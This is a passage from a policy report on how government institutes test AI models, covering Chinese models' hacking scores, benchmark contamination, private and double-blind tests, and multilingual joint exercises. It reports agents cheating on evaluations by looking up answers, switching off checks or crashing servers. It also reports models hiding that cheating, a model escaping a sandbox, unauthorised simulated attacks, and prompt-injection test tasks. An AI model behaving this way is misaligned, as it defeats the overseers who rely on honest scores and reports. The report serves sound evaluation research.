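Neither institute appears to have published an assessment of GLM-5.3 or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, both of which are far better at hacking than the models they replaced. UK AISI also planned to test K3 again once it could download the weights, but its list of posts up to 26 October includes no results from a retest.

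### What Z.ai and Moonshot did next

In August, the month after CAISI's report, Z.ai published hacking scores for GLM-5.3, which it had not done for GLM-5.2. It also held back the weights for about two weeks while security partners tested the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

Z.ai may have read the government results. It compared GLM-5.3 with ExploitBench scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, the same figures as in the joint assessment, though both could have come from another published source. Z.ai also had a strong reason of its own to be careful, since GLM-5.3 had more than doubled its predecessor's score on the benchmark. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company had not intended so large an increase in the ability to build attacks.

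A two-week delay gives defenders some time, but it doesn't make the released weights safer unless the lab changes the model in the meantime. Z.ai also added filters and monitoring, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. People who run the weights themselves can leave out the filters and monitoring and try to undo the training.

Moonshot's approach may last longer because the company changed the model's training. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, it removed hacking material from both the training text and the simulated environments in which the model practises tasks. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026), the company says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

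The drop from 90.5% to 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test equals about 140 points on CAISI's scale, if each score is treated as the chance of solving a typical task. The released model is still about 370 points above K3.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro scored slightly lower, but would have scored higher than DeepSeek's model without the cuts. Moonshot therefore avoided giving criminals a better free tool than they already had, but the cuts do little to reduce the danger as long as criminals can download DeepSeek's model.

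Nobody outside Moonshot has shown how easily further training could restore the missing skills. On 26 October, UK AISI published a related study of open models that work with proteins. Filtering their training data was effective, but the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. The same may be true of a language model that already programs well and lacks only examples of attacks.

The joint assessment may have influenced Moonshot, since it reported in July that K3's safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting attacks. Other pressures were at least as strong. K3 drew criticism in August for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers. The White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips, and the company was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). China also proposed export controls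 on some AI hacking tools in October, but only about a week before the release, which was probably too late to have changed the training unless Moonshot knew about the proposal in advance.

### Safety testing or trade rivalry

CAISI's reports on Chinese models serve a political purpose as well as a technical one. CAISI publishes them under instructions in the AI Action Plan, and when the DeepSeek study came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business, so few people would expect the department to be neutral about foreign competitors.

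Some of the DeepSeek study's methods are also open to criticism. NIST claims in a heading of its summary that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but the evidence under it is that one American model cost 35% less on average. The headline security figures compare open DeepSeek models with leading American ones. Only one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, had open weights, and the summary doesn't give its results separately, so readers can't tell how much of the difference reflects Chinese development and how much is typical of open models. The propaganda test checks only for Chinese official positions, so it could not have detected a bias towards the US government's.

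CAISI's later work answers part of this criticism because it includes favorable results that an agency seeking only to discredit Chinese models would have left out. In its next DeepSeek report, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well and that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. AISI, which answers to a different government, also found that Chinese models trailed in hacking and cost less.

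CAISI's choice of what to publish is harder to defend. It tests American companies' models under agreements that keep the results confidential, but publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models. Its reports include how often GLM-5.2 answers dangerous biology questions, but very little about the faults CAISI has found in American models. AISI is more even-handed. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

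Chinese coverage has its own slant. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models are only about 3% behind their American rivals. A gap that small can coexist with a lag of several months, because scores are close together on tests that most leading models have nearly mastered. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 were three points apart on one mathematics benchmark but 39 apart on a set of hacking problems.

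Independent testers have less reason to favour either country. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on economically useful tasks, gave 60 points to GLM-5.3 and 63 to Claude Opus 5, a smaller gap than one might expect from CAISI's reports. But its ranking measures usefulness, so a lab can score well even if its safeguards are poor. For severe risks, Concordia AI's regular tests are a better check on the Western results, because Concordia is based in Beijing and also found the risks growing this year.

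*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler 2026) argues that the US should neither ban advanced Chinese models nor ignore their risks. Testing the models is compatible with that position even if the tester has mixed motives, as long as it publishes enough detail for others to check its work. The 21-page GLM-5.2 report mostly meets this standard, but the K3 assessment, which is shorter and leaves its comparison models unnamed, does not.

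### Choosing a model from these reports

American companies have kept adopting Chinese models despite the warnings, though Senator Budd may be right that CAISI's reports steered some businesses away from DeepSeek. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese models were already widely used across the economy, mainly because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. Much of this use is hard to track.

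Suppose the 20-person firm with the lease-reading tool wants to stop paying a large lab and run GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Someone could hide instructions in a lease, so the hijacking results are the most relevant part of CAISI's report, and they are encouraging. The poor results on biology matter much less for a tool that only answers questions about leases. The firm would still have to test its own product, especially after any fine-tuning. It can't rerun CAISI's hijacking test, which is private, but Inspect Evals has public tests of the same kind.

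CAISI's report describes no search for backdoors, which could make a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Running the model without internet access would limit the damage from a backdoor, whichever country the model came from.

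The firm's bigger problem is that the information is already out of date. Z.ai has replaced GLM-5.2 with a better model that no Western government has publicly assessed, so the firm would have to use the older model if it wants one with a government report.

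## Published tests and held-out tests

No developer can train a model on CAISI's private hijacking test, but the lease firm can't use it either. A small developer needs to see a test's questions to find out which ones its product fails and why. A buyer or regulator is better off with a held-out test, whose questions developers have never seen, because a good score on a published test may only show that the answers were in the model's training data. The tests in Inspect Evals are public, but CAISI and NIST now keep some of theirs private.

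### How a public score becomes inflated

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident because developers train models on much of the public internet, where researchers post their benchmarks.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions.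 Given only the identification code for one problem, Gemini reproduced details of the fix word for word.

OpenAI also asked engineers to examine 138 problems that an older model often failed. About 82 (59%) had serious faults. Some tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair would usually fail, but a model that remembered the original fix could pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

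Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that hadn't seen the fixes would be unlikely to score much above 84%. In CAISI's July tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87% and Mythos Preview scored 90%. Good guesses and CAISI's scoring, which counts the share of checks passed, could explain some of the excess, but models that had memorized some of the fixes would also produce scores like these.

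A developer can also inflate a score without training on the questions. Suppose the lease firm builds ten versions of its tool, each right 92% of the time, and runs them all on the same 150 questions. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best one will score about 95% by chance alone. The firm would mislead its customers by advertising that score, even though nobody had cheated. On new questions, the same version would probably score about 92%.

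### Cheating during the test

Agents can also look up the answers or fool the scorer while they take a test. In CAISI's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman call looking up answers "solution contamination". An agent might search the web for a walkthrough of a hacking challenge, or install a newer version of a program that already contains the fix. They call it "grader gaming" when an agent satisfies the scoring software without doing the task, such as by switching off the checks that a repair is supposed to pass.

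CAISI used an AI tool to search its old test logs for cheating. It found successful cheating in well under 1% of the logs for two public benchmarks, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. On its internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known software flaws, agents cheated in 4.8% of the logs by crashing the target server instead of breaking into it. All these rates are lower bounds.

Secrecy does little to prevent grader gaming, since an agent can crash a server without having seen the test. Publishing a test may even help people catch cheating. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* credits users of SWE-bench Verified with discovering that agents were reading later fixes in a project's history. Secrecy is more useful against agents looking up answers. When Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, blocked access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored, models'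 performance fell by about 15%.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model checked sometimes tried to cheat on AISI's hacking tests. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. The rate of cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic had found that more capable models generally cheated more when given deliberately impossible tasks.

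AISI staff read transcripts by hand before they publish a capability score, which delays results. A firm with 150 test cases can read its transcripts in a few days, and it should, because a buyer who sees only the final score can't tell whether the agent did the work.

### NIST's sequestered tests

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) offers held-out tests to any developer that accepts its rules. It began in July 2026, with testing due to start in August. NIST publishes the task and the scoring method but never gives developers the test data. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three tests, all using images.

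| Test | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | Estimate the chances that a measurement shows no dot, one dot or two |
| Human genome | 10,000 | Decide whether a set of genetic variants has been identified correctly |
| Public safety | 3,000 | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency |

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons, and researchers hope to build quantum computers from them. NIST plans to add harder tasks in these fields and, eventually, hundreds of tests in others. The first three tests measure skills that a laboratory or an emergency service might want, not whether a model is safe.

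To take part, a developer contacts NIST, signs a participation agreement and adapts its model to NIST's programming interface. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises to test models in the order they arrive, but it will accept only a "very limited number" in the first of the programme's four phases. It protects the models and data as controlled unclassified information, the US government's category for sensitive material that is not secret.

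The developer gets a score with a margin of error, and NIST puts both on a public leaderboard with the names of the model and the organisation that submitted it. A small firm that does badly can't keep the result private, though it could in Singapore's sandbox. NIST doesn't promise to tell developers which images their models got wrong, so the programme gives them little help with improving a model. Telling them would gradually reveal the test's contents.

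In mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed a single entry, an unnamed example model. Its error on the quantum dot test was 0.27. A model that ignored the images and always gave each of the three answers a one-third chance would have an error of at most ((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²)/3, or about 0.22. On the genome test, the example model's average error rate was 56%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The leaderboard doesn't show these baselines, so a buyer could easily miss how poor the scores are.

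Most small firms could probably afford to take part. NIST mentions no fee in its published rules. Even at two cents of computing per question, all 13,641 questions would cost less than $300, though adapting the model would also take some engineering time. Relevance is a bigger obstacle. A start-up with a model for reading genome images could use the results to win customers, but the lease firm has no reason to enter.

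The lease firm might gain more by supplying test data. NIST also invites organisations to submit an original dataset and a task, and then measures leading models on them. The firm could learn which model reads leases best without running the comparison itself. But it would need its customers' permission to share their leases. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets that are easy to add and likely to have a large impact. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

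### GLM-5.2 on a public and a private test

CAISI already uses its own private test, PortBench, alongside public ones. In PortBench, an agent must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes. The table shows results on PortBench and SWE-bench Verified from the reports on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
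|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 5.7 points on the public test and by 36.3 on the private one. Chance can't account for the difference between these gaps, since the 95% interval is roughly 0 to 11 points for the public gap and 26 to 46 for the private gap. Converted to CAISI's capability scale, the gaps are about 60 and 280 points, so the difference isn't just due to scores bunching together near the top of an easier test. The conversion is rough because PortBench gives partial credit.

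Contamination would produce this pattern. If Z.ai's training data included many of the public problems and their fixes, GLM-5.2 would do well on those and much worse on a test it hadn't been trained on. CAISI calls PortBench "uncontaminated" and uses it to dispute Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 codes about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6, which got 60%.

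But the two tests also measure different skills, repairing one fault in a Python project and rewriting a whole program in another language. A model trained on thousands of similar repairs, none of them among the 500 in the benchmark, could be good at repairs and mediocre at rewriting.

The other models' scores give more reason to doubt that GLM-5.2's results prove contamination. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same pair of scores as GLM-5.2, so PortBench may be harder and spread strong and weak models further apart. Claude Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and loses by 17 on the private one, so if GLM-5.2's results were proof of contamination, Opus 4.8 would be suspect too. OpenAI's audit found that all three American models it tested had been exposed to some of SWE-bench Verified, so contamination could explain GLM-5.2's larger gap only if it had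 helped GLM-5.2 more than GPT-5.5.

A better check would use new problems from the same kind of Python project, created after both models finished training. If GLM-5.2's score fell much further than GPT-5.5's on the new problems, contamination would be the most likely explanation. A small lab could run the same check on its own model before publishing a score.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't inspect PortBench for mistakes. OpenAI could read the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and it later found dozens of faulty ones even though three experts had reviewed each problem before release. PortBench may have similar faults. For example, a hidden check might reject a correct program for printing an extra space, and Z.ai couldn't discover the error and object. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish an in-depth description of PortBench. That would help outsiders judge the design, but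 they would need to see the individual checks to find a wrong one.

Testing can also expose private questions. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 itself, but it used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, and a company that hosts its own model may be able to record what a tester sends. Contracts can forbid this, and there is no sign that either company used CAISI's questions. Testing an application developer's product can expose the questions to both the developer and the lab whose model the product uses.

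People who can't see a test have to trust whoever runs it, which is a lot to ask of foreign developers when the tester is part of the US Commerce Department. The administration has also kept its voluntary testing framework and its hacking benchmarks secret. The UK's AISI has been somewhat more open. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes its joint work with a coalition of evaluation researchers.

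### Tests that are dangerous to publish

Some tests would have to stay private even if no model trained on them. A hacking test may contain working attacks on software that people still use, and the answers to a chemistry test may include steps for making a poison. CAISI (2026) announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working with confidential data. In the announcement, CAISI gave national security as one reason for keeping test material secret, along with data protection and intellectual property.

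DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISI, is one such test. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, written to sound like ordinary chemistry with both good and bad uses. Scale tested about 30 leading models in October. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly.

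More worryingly, models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company held the questions back so that models would not have seen them. The possibility of misuse is an equally good reason to withhold them.

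A small lab that trains a chemistry model can't practise on DualChem and probably has no expert who could write a substitute. The testers could still help by reporting a score for each subject. If the lab learned that its model answered risky questions about synthesis too readily, it could work on that weakness without seeing the questions.

### Designs that mix open and closed tests

The simplest compromise is to publish the method and keep the questions private. NIST does this in AITE. Its specification for the quantum dot test (NIST, 2026), released in May, gives the exact task, the scoring formula and how the images were labelled, including independent checks by four experts. An outsider can use the formula to work out what blind guessing would score without seeing the images. This approach suits small labs that train their own models and want a result customers will believe. It is less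 useful to an application developer trying to find out why its product fails, though the developer can copy the method and write its own questions, with help from guidance such as AI 800-2.

Testers can also replace the questions regularly. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed nine tests in the company's current index and 14 older ones in a legacy section. Companies sometimes retire a test because the best models have nearly mastered it. When a government institute retires a set of questions that is safe to publish, it could release the set so that small developers could practise on it and outsiders could look for mistakes. Firms that fine-tune open models would benefit most, because they need to retest often and could reuse each old set. But somebody has to pay for new questions every time, and scores from different years are hard to compare unless testers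 run some models on both versions.

Small developers probably benefit most from a public practice set paired with a private one. The developer uses the practice questions to find and fix faults, and the buyer looks at the private score. If the tester divides one pool of questions at random, the difference between the two scores also shows how much the developer has tuned its model to the public half. If a model gets 84% of 500 public questions right but only 71% of 500 private ones, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so a 13-point gap is far too large to be chance. Comparing PortBench with SWE-bench Verified can't show such tuning, because their questions come from different pools.

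China's filing system works somewhat like this, since officials add their own questions to those a company writes. The design would also suit Singapore's Starter Kit. An application developer could practise on the public questions in Moonshot, and a tester could use the private questions when a bank or hospital wanted an independent result. If developers could take the private test as often as they liked, they could keep submitting versions until one scored well by luck, so the tester would have to limit attempts or report every score.

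Accredited testers could share one private bank of questions instead of each writing its own. Singapore's five accredited firms are obvious candidates, though there seems to be no such bank yet. A small developer could hire one of them to explain its application's faults in general terms, which a leaderboard can't do. But a tester that wants repeat business might reveal too much about the questions. The foundation could withdraw accreditation from a firm whose clients suddenly did much better on the shared questions than on new ones.

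A more technical form of shared access hides the test questions from the developer and the model from the tester. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods neglected the tester's privacy. In August 2026, Google tried a possible solution on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the tests ran inside a protected area of Google's cloud, where cryptographic checks confirmed that each side's material stayed private. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own unpublished questions. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, ran a set from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains benchmarks.

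The pilot went well beyond a 2024 trial by AISI and Anthropic, which used only public questions and the old public model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. But the pilot still depended on the cloud of the company whose model was being tested. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical report on the pilot, also notes that Gemini was hard to run with only components from open-source libraries, and that the largest models will need many linked machines.

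For now, the method mainly suits labs with valuable closed models and engineers to spare. A lab that publishes its weights doesn't need it, since a tester can download the model and run private questions on its own computers. A small lab with a closed model could benefit if an institute ran the protected system and let the lab upload its model. The lab could then have its model tested on a foreign government's private questions without giving that government the weights.

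## The national institutes' joint testing exercises

To test a foreign lab's model, a government needs staff who can run the test and interpret the score. The Network's members practised this in three joint exercises, which they published between November 2024 and July 2025, and they added written guidance in July 2026. The largest AI developers have taken notice of some of the findings. Smaller developers could also use the test questions, but there is little sign that they do.

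### The Network and its name

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, under American leadership. Kenya is its only African member, and India is not a member. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) reports that members meeting in Canada in July 2025 discussed renaming the Network, after Britain and the US had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, but that some opposed the idea. Members agreed on the current name in December, after Britain led calls for a change, according to *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025).

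Britain also took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The name suits the joint exercises better than the old one did, since they had concentrated on measurement from the start. CAISI, which represents the US, also takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

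### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They were willing to use benchmarks that leading models had probably already mastered, because they wanted to compare their testing procedures.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three scores at first differed by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The teams compared code and transcripts and found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's reply in different ways, and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they removed these differences, the apparent error rate in Singapore's test of the same model fell by more than half. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American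 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The model scored 82.7 in the US, where the testers refined their instructions and asked it to reason step by step. It scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain, where the testers gave only basic instructions. None of these scores is wrong, but if customers in all three countries required at least 80, a small firm selling a product built on this model would qualify only in the US.

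The US institute also ran a benchmark in 14 languages. The model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the worked examples in the prompts were in English, which may have widened the gap. Members concluded that future tests should involve native speakers.

### Ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the next exercise, whose first results came out in February 2025. It covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, would help with crime, privacy breaches or copyright violations, or could be jailbroken. Singapore ran all the tests on Moonshot, and Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese ones. A third model rated the answers, and people fluent in each language then rated them independently.

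*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Most languages scored slightly below English, though English answers were worse than those in other languages on privacy. Jailbreaks drew the most unsafe answers, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them safely. Scarce training data can't fully explain this, since Japanese is well represented online.

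The automated judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, a model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge passed the answer because of the warning. In one French test, the model had to protect the password "Delta012". It refused to reveal the password but added that it was not "Delta012", and the judge marked this as a successful defence.

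Translation caused other problems. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that one model answered half the prompts entirely in English and most of the rest in Mandarin, so its marks are little evidence of how safe it is in Cantonese. One prompt was meant to get the models to infringe T. S. Eliot's copyright, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016. In Farsi, a model advised someone whose neighbour was making unlicensed guns to talk to the neighbour directly, while the English answer advised against contact and suggested reporting it. A single person marked all the Farsi answers, so some of the marks may reflect that person's own opinions.

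Britain led a separate strand on hacking. It used Inspect to test Mistral Large on two benchmarks, one of them an internal French set, and Japan and Korea translated the tasks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the members had agreed on prompts beforehand, which saved them much of the reconciling they had done in 2024, but it gives no scores.

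### Agents, fraud and hacking

The exercise on agents came next, on 17 July 2025, and was timed to coincide with the meeting in Canada, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The US did not take part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay.

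Some tasks were openly malicious, such as retrieving someone else's chat history. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A few were easy to get wrong, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. The agents used simulated tools, so they couldn't do any real damage.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller, open one 23%. These figures reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it tried a harmless task but couldn't operate the tools. This happened in about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. For a pass rate of 40% on 156 tasks, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across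 languages.

Two models served as judges, and both did worse than the judge in the earlier exercise. One disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Random guessing would produce disagreement in about 50%. The judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually too lenient. Translators also had to adapt the code of the simulated tools. If they changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail and the agent could lose marks.

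For the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 exercises, changing one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference, including rewording the prompt, removing a tool and doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens. More randomness in the output worsened one model's results but not the other's. Repeating the exercises mattered more. On the easier benchmark, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some of its ten attempts but not on others, so a single attempt would not have reliably shown whether it could solve them. The finding on token limits now looks less reliable, because AISI later found that larger budgets do raise success rates in hacking tests.

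*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that no further joint exercise had appeared by October 2026. Some members have worked together in smaller groups, as AISI and CAISI did on Kimi K3.

### What a newer institute gains

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each institute did. The 2024 report names only the three leaders, so the table starts with the language exercise.

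| Member | Languages and hacking, early 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led; ran the language tests | Led; ran the fraud and leak tests |
| UK | Led and ran the hacking tests | Led and ran hacking tests |
| Japan | Co-led; ran Japanese tests | Translated and marked |
| Australia | Ran Mandarin tests | Ran hacking tests |
| France | Supplied a hacking benchmark; marked | Supplied tasks; ran its own variations |
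| South Korea | Translated and marked | Ran its own variations |
| EU | Contributed to analysis | Ran hacking tests |
| Canada | Translated and marked | Translated and marked |
| Kenya | Marked and analysed Kiswahili | Wrote ten fraud tasks; translated and marked |
| US | Contributed to analysis | Did not take part |

Several institutes did more the second time. In early 2025 South Korea had only translated, marked and analysed results. By July it was testing how an agent's behaviour changed with the randomness of its output and the size of the model, running each setting five times. The EU's AI Office also moved from analysis to running models. Both could work from Singapore's marking guides or Britain's test set-up, and developing these alone would have taken them much longer.

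Kenya's institute contributed ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, whereas most of the other material came from English-language benchmarks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring method, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. Adan and colleagues argue that Kenya lacks control as well as resources, because other institutes decide what counts as harm and how to measure it. They found no document giving Kenya the right to rerun the tests.

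This argument has some force, but Canada is rich and has no recorded model runs either. Both countries may have preferred to specialise, and the reports may leave out some of their work. Vij and colleagues also put the datasets from the language exercise in Moonshot's public repository, so Kenya's institute doesn't need permission to test a new model with them. A full set for one language has 699 prompts. At 1,000 tokens each and $5 per million tokens, a run would cost about $3.50, and marking the answers at two minutes each would take about 23 hours.

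Hacking tests take much more computing power. Ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks in Cybench, the harder of the two benchmarks, could use up to a billion tokens per model. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no dedicated computing power on the public record, so it would struggle to repeat these tests.

It is less clear what members have done with the material at home. Singapore's institute has kept testing, but the unpublished questions it used in Google's August pilot did not come from the exercises. The reports on the exercises do not cover how the material was used after publication. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which may show whether Kenya, Japan or South Korea has reused it.

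### The July 2026 guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, at about the time it completed its guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, builds on NIST's AI 800-2 and covers the use of existing tests. It advises evaluators to decide first what they want to measure, start with small trial runs, report margins of error, and check automated judges against human marks on a representative sample. Following these recommendations would have prevented or exposed many of the problems in the exercises.

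The guidance also tells evaluators not to refine their prompts on the questions they use for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests looking at two to five questions by hand, using 70% to 80% of the set for refinement and keeping 20% to 30% for the final test. This split would leave a small firm with too few questions for a precise score. The firm with the lease-reading tool has 150 questions, so it would keep 30 to 45. If the tool got 92% of 40 questions right, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and the firm should probably keep most of its questions for the final test.

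The guidance does not cover agents or attempts to defeat safeguards, the main subjects of the two larger exercises. It also omits tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. It does not explain how to build a new test, which application developers in Singapore's pilot most often had to do. It contains almost nothing on testing in different languages, though members had agreed in February that evaluations should take languages and cultures into account. The Network plans to work on agents next.

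According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members and companies had not settled after their San Diego meeting whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, or how flexible report templates should be. They had also left open what evaluators should disclose, what they should prioritise when money is short, and how to test whole systems. Canada, France and Singapore each published a paper on one of those three questions. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute favours openness about aims and methods but would withhold dangerous test material and details of successful jailbreaks.

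Each of these papers gives the view of a single institute. The joint guidance still leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice and which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize. A small developer would probably want those answers more than anything in the document.

### Whether developers use any of it

The largest developers have read at least some of the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the leading labs' industry body, cites the language exercise's findings on jailbreaks and unreliable automated judges. It recommends checking these judges separately in each language and calls the institutes "natural partners" for developing tests in local languages. But it does not name a company that has run the Network's prompts or changed a model because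 of them.

Smaller developers can download the language prompts from Moonshot's repository and rebuild much of the agent exercise from public benchmarks. The hacking strand, for example, used CAISI's version of Cybench, which is on GitHub. A company launching a chatbot in Kenya could start with several hundred free Kiswahili prompts, though no small developer seems to have reported doing so. The prompts have been public for more than a year, so newer models may have trained on them. Some are also poor translations. A question about a man in Yokohama translated into Telugu, for example, is a poor guide to what people in Hyderabad will ask.

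The results are even less useful to a firm choosing a model. Vij and colleagues kept the models anonymous, so a reader can't tell whether Mistral Large or Gemma 2 was safer. Anonymity probably made it easier for ten governments to cooperate, but it removed the information customers would most want.

Shared methods should still help firms that sell in several countries. If customers in France, Japan and Singapore all accepted the same procedure, a supplier could prepare one test and one report instead of three. It would still have to pay fluent speakers to check the answers in each language. The saving depends on customers and regulators accepting the results, and the July guidance does not commit any member to accepting another country's tests.

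So far the exercises have mostly trained government staff. Their stated purpose was to improve the members' methods, and the listed contributors came from the institutes and related public bodies. Australia, for example, used researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Companies may benefit later if outside evaluators read the guidance and then test small firms' products, as Singapore's accredited testers could.

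An institute could also help a local developer more directly by marking a sample of its model's answers in the local language. At two minutes each, 200 answers would take one person about a day. The developer could compare these marks with its automated judge's to find out how far it could trust the judge, which it could not learn from the Network's published averages.

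## How much of a safety team's work these resources can replace

Public resources now cover much of the engineering needed to test a model. They help much less with choosing which failures matter, fixing them, and dealing with the ones that appear after release. A small developer can therefore manage with fewer testing specialists, but it still needs someone who understands the results and has the authority to delay a release.

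### Task by task

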